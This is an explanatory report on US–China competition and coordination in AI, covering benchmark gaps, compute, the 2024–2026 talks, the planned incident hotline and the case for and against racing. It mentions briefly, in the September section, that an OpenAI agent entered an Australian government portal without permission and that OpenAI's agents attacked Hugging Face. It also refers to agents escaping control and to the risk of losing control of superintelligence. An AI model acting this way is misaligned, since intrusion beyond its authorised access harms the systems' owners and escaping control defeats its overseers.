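# US–China coordination on artificial intelligence and the race for AI leadership

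## Who is ahead in AI, and what would coordination between the two countries mean?

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each government treats AI as central to its economic and military power. American companies have led since large language models reached the public in late 2022, with Chinese companies some months behind. Many people in Washington call this an AI race, meaning a contest in which the lead brings lasting power and speed therefore matters more than most other aims. But some of AI's dangers cross borders, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI.

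### Models, chips and controls

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Developers make one by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until it writes, reasons and programs well. Frontier models are improving quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model in March 2023, scores 126 on the Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scores 159.

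Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, and the largest American data centres hold hundreds of thousands of them. The American company Nvidia designs the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. American export controls limit which chips, chip-making tools and computing services companies may sell or rent to Chinese users. The Biden administration wrote the main controls in October 2022 and October 2023, and analysts still disagree about what they have achieved.

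Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download them, run them on their own machines and change them. Most leading American models are closed. They stay on the developer's computers, and customers use them through an interface that the developer can monitor or shut off.

The United States and China matter most in AI because no other country is close to them. According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of its index since 2023 has come from the United States, with China closest behind. France's Mistral AI released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025 with a score of 135, below the 139 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached with its R1 model that January. Britain is home to Google DeepMind, but an American company owns it. Taiwan and the Netherlands have a different kind of influence, since neither the United States nor China can make frontier chips without them.

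The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean artificial intelligence in general, which is why Washington calls the talks announced in September the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Researchers use "superintelligence" more narrowly, to mean AI far more capable than humans, which is so far hypothetical. The talks are not limited to that kind of AI, despite their American name.

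### Where the two countries stand

Several organisations combine the results of many tests into one score. Epoch AI has its index, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests AI models, has an estimate that it applied to DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April (CAISI, 2026). *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that uses LiveBench, a public set of questions and puzzles. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the most recent standings, from late November, which come from the company Artificial Analysis. The company had recently changed its method.

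| Index | Leading American model | Leading Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's estimate, April 2026 (CAISI) | GPT-5.5: 1260 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 800 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, May 2026 (Epoch AI) | GPT-5.5 Pro: 159.4 | Kimi K2.6: 151.6 |
| LiveBench, early October 2026 (The Business Times) | Anthropic's best model: 83.4 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 81.1 |
| Artificial Analysis index, November 2026 (Ahmed) | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47 |

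The American model leads in every row, but its lead is 3 per cent on LiveBench and more than a quarter on the Artificial Analysis index. Most of that difference probably comes from the tests. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 96 per cent on a 2024 mathematics contest, which is now too easy to separate them. On PortBench, where a model must rewrite a program in another programming language and CAISI keeps the tasks private, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and DeepSeek 44 per cent. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence finds that the gap shrank from 15 per cent early in 2026 to 3 per cent in October, but the percentages alone don't show whether China has caught up or the questions have become too easy.

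CAISI handles this with a technique borrowed from school examinations. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tasks. On the resulting scale, GPT-5.5 is 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, which means the American model's odds of solving a given task are more than ten times as high. CAISI is a US government office, so its results call for some caution. But it committed to its tests before it had the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

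Analysts prefer to measure gaps in time rather than points, because a gap in points means little to most people. The capability lag is the time between one group first reaching a level of performance and another group reaching it. Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model on each day and measures how long it has been since the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The 14-month lag was in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The lag grows every day until a new Chinese model comes out, then drops. Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was about five months behind when it came out in April 2026, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed its score the previous November.

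CAISI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro is eight months behind American models. In DeepSeek's own report, which used tests the company chose, the model matched American models released only two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5. This pattern seems to be general. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting could make those models look worse than they are.

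### An open-weight lag is not a Chinese lag

Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four months on average. This figure is often cited in arguments about China, but it does not measure how far Chinese models trail American ones. Alibaba sells access to some of its Qwen models without releasing the weights, and Google and OpenAI have both released open-weight models, so open-weight models and Chinese models only partly overlap.

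For much of 2026, the distinction between open-weight and Chinese models hardly mattered at the top, because the best open model was also Chinese. It mattered a good deal earlier. From January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models was three months, compared with seven for Chinese models over nearly the same period. Different statistical tests may explain part of that gap, but Meta, an American company, was also releasing some of the strongest open models at the time. The two measures could diverge again. If an American developer released the weights of a frontier model, the open-weight lag would disappear without any progress by Chinese developers. That lag would grow if Chinese companies stopped releasing weights, even if their models got no worse.

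The four-month estimate also depends on a lenient test. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of simulated re-runs of the data. If the open model must score higher outright, the lag becomes six months. A rough calculation gives a similar result. The average gap was eight points, which is about seven months of progress at Epoch AI's estimated frontier pace of 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI adds that the true gap may be larger still, partly because leading closed developers don't always release their best models.

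A lag matters most immediately in hacking, where it is roughly how long defenders have before attackers can download what only a few companies offer today. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later finding, from October, of a six- to seven-month lag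 for GLM-5.3 on cyber tests.

A single leaderboard can make the gap between the two countries look smaller than other tests do. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead, based on a ranking for building the visible part of websites. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) showed it well behind the strongest American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. When given 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 cases on average. Kimi K3 still completed the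 whole network attack in one of ten tries, so its lower scores do not mean it is harmless.

Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, gives the lowest estimate of the gap, two to three months, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. His evidence is mostly about the market. Four of the six most-used models on the model marketplace OpenRouter in April 2026 were Chinese, and new Chinese models score within a few per cent of American ones at about a tenth of the price. This is good evidence that many customers find Chinese models close enough, but it says little about the hardest tasks, where the gap is widest. For general ability, a gap of five to eight months best fits the Epoch AI and CAISI measurements, though both cover only publicly available models and neither runs past May 2026.

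### Compute and money

The gap between the US and China is much larger in resources than in models. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, estimates that the US has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Chinese developers also rent computing power abroad and obtain smuggled chips, according to Chan's (2026) testimony to a US House of Representatives committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Both are hard to count, so the ratio is only approximate.

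According to Kyle Chan, Alibaba intends to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, about nine times as much per company per year. The American companies have since raised their plans. This comparison overstates the American lead a little, because the American figure is for capital spending, which includes things other than AI, and because it leaves out Chinese state money, such as a new $138 billion venture fund with robotics as a key target. China also trails in revenue, with its six leading AI companies together earning about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours.

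The United States has sixteen times China's compute but leads by perhaps half a year, which shows how poorly inputs predict what a model can do. But if both countries have equally good models, the one with far more chips can run far more copies, for more customers or more researchers, and a lag in months doesn't measure that advantage. Neither compute nor the lag measures adoption. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers care less about reaching the frontier first than about getting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices. By that standard, China may be doing better than any index of models suggests. Its models have already overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

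### A ladder of coordination

Coordination is any arrangement by which the two governments adjust what they do about AI in light of each other. It doesn't require a treaty, or friendship. The forms it can take differ in how much each side has to reveal and how much freedom it gives up, and they can be set out roughly from the least demanding to the most:

1. Exchanging information. Each side tells the other something and remains free to act as it likes. The incident channel, a direct line for warnings of serious AI incidents that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up, belongs here.
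2. Parallel domestic action. Each government acts at home in the expectation that the other will do something similar, and nobody signs anything. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar cuts. An equivalent for AI would be for both governments to require tests of hacking ability before a developer releases a model's weights.
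3. Joint technical work. Specialists from both governments run a test or develop a method together. The assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI is an example, though between allies.
4. A shared declaration. Leaders commit themselves in public to a principle, with no means of checking. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
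5. A verified limit. Both sides accept a ceiling or a ban, together with verification, the means by which each checks that the other is keeping to it. The clearest examples come from nuclear arms control: the treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987 banned a whole class of missiles and let each side's inspectors visit the other's bases.

The order is only approximate. Two presidents may find it easier to sign a declaration than to let each side's specialists see how the other tests a model for dangerous abilities, which would put the fourth rung below the third. A higher rung also doesn't always do more good, since a timely warning can be worth more than a principle if nobody checks whether the two countries follow it.

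### Two questions that people run together

Debates about AI often confuse two questions: whether the US and Chinese governments can find useful common ground on safety and governance while they compete, and whether American leadership depends mainly on what the United States does at home or on what China does. Some people argue that America leads through its own chips, capital and talent, and conclude that it doesn't need to deal with Beijing. Others conclude that the lead doesn't matter because the risks are shared.

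Whether the American lead depends on China doesn't determine whether coordination would be useful. Even if the United States owes its lead entirely to its own efforts, a criminal group could download a Chinese open-weight model, strip out its safeguards and use it to attack American hospitals. No American company could withdraw the model or restore the safeguards. The Chinese developer couldn't either once the weights were public, so the time to act is before release, when the decision lies with the developer and the government in Beijing. Chan describes a harder case, in which an attacker splits the work between American and Chinese models so that no single company sees enough to be suspicious. A two-year American lead would not help much with that. Conversely, the lead might depend heavily on Chinese choices, such as how many chips Beijing lets its companies buy, and the two governments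 might still find nothing useful to agree on.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes an argument that connects the two questions. He says democracies can slow the development of AI only by as much as they lead, because beyond that Chinese projects would pull ahead. On this view, an eight-month lead allows a pause twice as long as a four-month lead does, so it matters a great deal which of the measurements above a government believes. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none of them had a clear answer.

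## What have the two governments agreed so far?

By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed in writing to hold talks on AI, to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, and to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said their presidents had also agreed in conversation that AI should not take major military action on its own. None of these commitments limits which models either country may build or release.

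### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) describes a discussion of AI risks, global governance and "issues of mutual concern". The delegations produced no joint statement. Each government published its own account, in which the Americans objected to Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions.

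The Biden administration held only one round of talks with China on AI, in Geneva. When the two governments returned to the subject in September 2026, China's Commerce Ministry counted that session as the first. This history doesn't support the view of Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, that Geneva made AI a standing item in talks between the two governments.

Biden and Xi got further when they met in Lima in November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The rule is narrow because a government could let AI watch for missile launches, work out where the missiles were heading and recommend a response, and still comply as long as a person gave the order. Sun calls the consensus a clear red line, but he also thinks a complete ban on AI in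 nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. He proposes that the two sides go through nuclear operations step by step and agree where AI is too dangerous to use. He doesn't expect either side to open its nuclear systems to the other soon, so for now neither can check whether the other is complying.

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and met Xi in Busan, South Korea, that autumn. Afterwards, Sun writes, both sides said they would continue to advance mutually beneficial cooperation in AI. This statement did not commit either side to anything specific.

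### Beijing, May 2026

Trump went to Beijing in mid-May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since his own in 2017. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 17 May, opens with an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and an invitation for Xi to visit Washington. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that neither government's readout of the meeting explicitly mentioned the technology issues between them.

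On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, told reporters that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website. The agreement came out only in spoken remarks, and Bessent was the first to mention it. *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, treats Guo's remark as confirmation of Bessent's.

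The agreement Guo described had no date, name or list of topics. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum run from Stanford University, specialists considered what DigiChina calls the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. Their caution was reasonable, since the Geneva talks had also begun with two presidents agreeing that their officials should talk. This time the talks took four months to start.

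### The September consultations

Pressure for talks grew over the summer. In June an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out online tasks by itself, got into an Australian government portal without permission. By September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were all calling for stricter regulation of frontier AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that regulation would require cooperation with China, but he also wanted to keep China from becoming the dominant AI power. Each side first suspected a trick, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" to help China. The Chinese leadership and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States.

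On 20 September Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York for economic and trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports only that the teams discussed AI, without giving details. In a CNBC interview the next day, Bessent announced a formal dialogue with a hotline for AI safety incidents, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a report by Hong Kong's now財經. Bessent hoped the two sides would start work on protocols for dealing with AI agents that escape control and with non-state groups that misuse AI. He said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months.

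Bessent also raised the case of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. He blamed OpenAI's management and said that AI companies could slow their research at any time. So the American official in charge of the dialogue sees runaway agents both as a subject for talks with China and as something American companies could prevent themselves. *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, adds that Bessent suggested later sessions could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors.

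China's Commerce Ministry counts the AI agreement among the results of trade consultations held from 20 to 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. He Lifeng and Scott Bessent, who lead those consultations, agreed to set up the AI dialogue under the same arrangement. The ministry said they had already held the first session, on the risks and benefits of AI.

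Diplomats and security officials conducted the Geneva talks, but the new arrangement relies on two economic officials, Bessent and He. The advantage is that they meet often and both have direct access to their presidents. However, CAISI's model testers work for the Commerce Department, and Bessent has publicly disagreed with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions. The arrangement also ties the AI talks to a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027, so a dispute over tariffs could stop talks about runaway agents even if neither government had changed its mind about the agents.

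Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September for a three-day state visit. When he met Trump on the 24th, he said the two countries could "continue AI dialogue" and work together to guard against misuse of the technology, according to ChinaTechNews.

### One agreement in two texts

The White House published its account of the visit late on Friday 25 September, and China published its own, a list of eight points, the next day. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) is the English version of the Chinese list. AI is the seventh point, between cooperation against drug trafficking and the arrival of two giant pandas at Zoo Atlanta. ChinaTechNews quotes the American passage on AI in full.

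| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
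| Incidents | Agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two texts are close enough that the teams probably negotiated the wording together. The difference that drew the most attention was the name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the term, but China's text uses "AI" throughout. When reporters asked about the discrepancy, the Chinese foreign ministry politely avoided adopting the term. It said it attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording", but neither confirmed nor denied Trump's story, according to Mint's *US-China AI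 hotline*.

The dispute over the name makes little practical difference because both names cover the same technology. It could matter if an American official argued that a failure of an ordinary AI system was not an "SI incident" and so needed no warning, but nothing in the September text suggests that reading.

Accounts also differ on how many sessions the dialogue has had. Yeni Şafak reports that the US administration plans "inaugural talks" in November, but both texts refer to the "next exchange", and the Commerce Ministry says that the first session took place during the September consultations. The Chinese count is more convincing, since the White House's own wording implies an earlier session. That session was part of three or four days of talks that also dealt with tariffs, and the public knows only that the two teams exchanged views.

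The American wording for the date of the next dialogue, "by November", could mean before the month begins. The Commerce Ministry said before the end of November, and Yicai's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) says in the original Chinese that the dialogue will take place in November this year. A session late in the month would satisfy every version except the strictest reading of the American one.

In the last item on the Chinese list, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The item doesn't mention AI but could still matter for it. If an autonomous drone strayed across a line at sea, officers would want to reach their counterparts directly rather than through the Treasury. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit fell short of major breakthroughs, but that analysts think its working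 groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

### What counts as an incident?

In September, both governments wrote that they had agreed to establish the incident channel, but neither claimed that it existed yet. Neither text defines an incident, and Berkowitz points out that nobody had explained which events would require using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether an incident could be a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the channel.

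The channel's usefulness depends on these details. Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's computers during a test. Chinese engineers would see an attack coming from the United States. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whom The Straits Times also quotes, finds it unclear how either government could assure the other that it hadn't ordered such an attack. A quick call would help if the American government knew what had happened, if the Chinese official who answered had the authority to hold back a response, and if Beijing believed the explanation. The September texts provide for the call and leave the rest to later talks.

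Little of this had changed in public by the eve of the November summit. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), published on 17 November, reports that the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The Straits Times likewise describes the hotline as an idea that Trump and Xi would try to advance in Shenzhen, so the channel was evidently not yet working. Officials may still have made progress privately, since both governments may have good reasons to withhold operational details.

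### Bessent's speech

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said Washington wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He repeated that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. EconoTimes adds that he wanted either side to be able to send prompt warnings about incidents involving its own models. This is slightly more specific than the September texts, because the warning would come from the government whose model had gone wrong.

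Bessent said he expected the two governments to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology. Neither topic is in the September texts. Shared testing methods might help a developer find a dangerous ability before releasing a model, whereas an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. Finding problems early matters particularly for Chinese open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them once they are released. But Bessent used "agreed" only for the channel. He said the Americans "expect" the exchange on testing and human control, which shows what one side hoped to discuss.

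He also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks confidence in the American lead made the talks easier because it gives Trump "more leeway" to approve them. Chan also told The Straits Times that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

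### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. It was their third meeting of the year. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip restrictions, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over a relationship with a woman suspected of being a Chinese agent. China's foreign ministry had called the spying accusations groundless. Bessent said the two presidents did not discuss the matter.

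Even so, the mood was warm. Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump told Xi that as long as the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem". Biden's talks with China on AI did not outlast his presidency, and a dialogue that depends on Trump and Xi getting along could be just as fragile.

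Trade talks had moved faster than AI talks since September. A joint Board of Trade, set up to negotiate tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and an agricultural working group was due to follow. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told Ng that farm trade is easier to advance than AI and chip controls, and that both sides may want to start with something easy. Tariffs are also easier to negotiate because officials can bargain over the dollar value of goods to include, while for AI they first have to agree on what counts as an incident.

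### Humans and military decisions

The main news about AI from Shenzhen came the day after the meeting, when Bessent told CNBC in another interview that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he described the agreement as being that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes all three versions.

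The three versions are not the same rule. Bessent's first version would prohibit a drone from selecting and destroying a single truck without human involvement, because a person must take part in that decision. The other two would allow it, since destroying one truck would hardly count as a major military action. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report, treats the narrower version as what was agreed. That reading seems more likely, since both armed forces would find it much easier to accept.

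Even the narrow version goes well beyond the nuclear statement of 2024, because it covers conventional war. Sun had suggested in May that the two countries extend the nuclear principle to other strategic systems, though he expected scholars and former officials to work out its scope first. But the new understanding is weaker in one respect, because the leaders affirmed human "control" in 2024, while Bessent used the word "involved". An officer with ten seconds to approve a computer-generated list of targets is involved but hardly in control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, made a similar point to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. He supports the understanding, but warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the two sides clearly define which decisions humans must make.

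The bigger weakness is that only one side has described the agreement. VOA reports that it was not in any written statement released after the talks. Bessent was on the trip and runs the American side of the dialogue, so he was well placed to know, and he would have had little to gain from inventing something that Beijing could deny. His account also fits what China accepted in 2024. But the White House had announced in September that the two sides agreed to use the name "super intelligence", and Beijing's own version was much less enthusiastic. The presidents very likely agreed on a general principle that humans should be involved in military decisions, but it is much less certain that Xi accepted any of Bessent's three versions.

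It is unclear from Trump's remarks how far he would go in coordinating with China on AI. He said he and Xi both want regulations on AI, according to a Fox News report that Mint cites. At the APEC summit the same week, he said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The two statements are compatible if he means that each country should write its own rules, a position that would suit parallel domestic action better than a treaty.

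In the same interview, Bessent described the military agreement as having nothing to do with competition, and said that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Separating the agreement from competition is plausible for a rule about launching major operations, since neither country gains much by letting a machine start a war that its leaders didn't want. Smaller decisions are harder to separate from the rivalry. VOA cites Liao's view that China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than an adversary, and keeping a human in the loop slows those decisions.

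### The November session and Miami

The leaders' summit in Shenzhen on the 19th was separate from the next session of the AI dialogue, although some earlier reporting conflated the two. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that the two sides had confirmed a session for 27 November and were preparing for it within the trade consultations. He Lifeng and Bessent had chaired the September session, and their teams had since discussed the agenda, participants and topics in several rounds, online and in person. This is a single report from before the event, so it is evidence that the session was planned, but not that it took place.

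Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami. Tariffs will probably take up much of their time, because the two sides have yet to finalise the cuts and the truce expires less than a month later. If the November session went ahead, Miami would be a natural place to announce how the two governments define an incident and who will answer the line, or to put the military understanding in writing.

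| Commitment | Written or oral | Specific or general | Carried out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government talks on AI, 2023 | Written, in separate accounts | General | Once, in Geneva in May 2024 |
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Written, in separate accounts | Specific, but limited to the decision itself | Neither side can check |
| A new government dialogue on AI, May 2026 | Oral, with later confirmation from Beijing | General | Yes: first session in September, by China's count |
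| Another session in November 2026 | Written, in both texts | Specific month, no public agenda | Planned for 27 November |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Written, in both texts | General: no definition of an incident | Not working by mid-November |
| Military memorandum on crisis communication, September 2026 | Written | Names a document, but sets no date and doesn't mention AI | Still to be concluded in September |
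| Exchange of testing methods, November 2026 | Oral, an American expectation | General | Depends on the dialogue |
| Humans in major military decisions, November 2026 | Oral, from Bessent only | General, in three versions | No written text and no means of checking |

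## Is this a race, and when does racing make sense?

Many American officials would resist any agreement with China to build AI more slowly, because they think the first country to build very advanced AI will hold power over the other for a long time. If they are right, caution could be more dangerous than racing. Racing makes sense when a lead lasts and rushing does little harm to either country. Whether it makes sense also depends on what each government expects the other to do.

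### The case for racing

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance. *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated version of the plan by the Washington think tank CNAS, reproduces its central claim that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits". An ecosystem here means chips, data centres, models and applications, and the companies and customers that rely on them.

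*AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a paper by the consultancy American Global Strategies that supports the plan, explains how those benefits would arise. A developing country that builds its public services on Chinese chips, cloud computing and models would also adopt Chinese technical standards, and Beijing could later use that dependence against the country. In war, commanders who combine data from satellites and sensors faster than their opponents would have a decisive advantage. And AI can raise productivity in every part of the economy, unlike nuclear weapons and precision missiles.

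The consultancy calls this contest a marathon, which fits the Action Plan's claim about the size of a country's AI ecosystem. A country could end up with the largest ecosystem without being first to any particular ability, so the claim is a good reason to invest and export but a weak reason to skip a month-long safety test.

The urgency comes from the argument that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give its owner a military advantage comparable perhaps only to nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions for that advantage to be decisive. The new ability has to arrive so suddenly that the other country can't keep up. It also has to defeat that country's nuclear deterrent, for example by locating all its missile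 submarines, because nobody can dictate terms to a government that can still destroy their cities. If both conditions hold, the country that comes second may never catch up.

Some senior American officials talk as though the stakes were this high. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved" to AI controlled by China. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has said the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose goals don't quite match those of the people using it.

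The American lead is only about five to eight months, which seems too short to be decisive. Supporters of racing answer that a short lead could matter much more if AI does AI research, often called recursive self-improvement. If the research output of each country's AI systems doubles every year, a country that is six months ahead gets about 1.4 times as much research done as the other. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same six months would contain six doublings, and the leader would get 64 times as much done. The follower would still be only six months behind, but the leader could do a great deal in that time.

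### Is there a finish line?

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the US and China are not in a race. They say military AI has no event like the first Moon landing that would decide a winner, because each country keeps adding abilities that the other then acquires. One country could win permanently only by using a temporary advantage to conquer its rival, wreck its ability to do AI research, or threaten it into permanent submission. They think politicians who want that should say so, because few voters would understand "winning the race" to mean attacking China.

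Nuclear history gives them some support. As Graylin notes, the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. During that time, the United States did not use its weapons to stop the Soviet programme. A superintelligent system might offer gentler methods, such as quietly sabotaging the rival's computers, so a future president might be more willing to act. But this would still be an attack, and the rival could anticipate it.

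Katzke and Futerman build their main objection on this point. They accept the decisive-advantage argument for the sake of discussion. If Beijing believed that an American project was about to cancel its nuclear deterrent, it would have a reason to attack the data centres first, perhaps with hackers or conventional missiles in the hope of keeping the war small. An AI system strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal danger to its own makers if they lost control of it, and the sudden growth in ability that a decisive advantage requires would leave them the least time to learn how to control it. The advantage may be real, but the danger grows with it, so anyone who argues for speed because the prize is large must also account for the danger.

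Slow military adoption can also keep a lead in the laboratory from becoming a lead in war. According to Graylin, approving a model for the American military's most sensitive networks can take more than 12 months, longer than the whole American lead. He cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used an Anthropic model that was 20 months old. An army that adopts good models quickly could be better equipped than one whose country has the best models but adopts them slowly.

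The economic case for being first is weaker still, at least for the models themselves. Social networks and operating systems become more valuable to each user as more people join, so an early leader is hard to dislodge. Arbel and Tokson see few such network effects in AI, because customers can switch models whenever another is cheaper or better, though they admit there are strong arguments on both sides. Graylin reports that the most popular model among users of the programming tool Cursor changed almost every month in 2025. But data centres and trained engineers are much harder to replace than a model, so American Global Strategies may still be right to worry about which country's equipment the rest of the world installs.

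### How quickly does a lead leak away?

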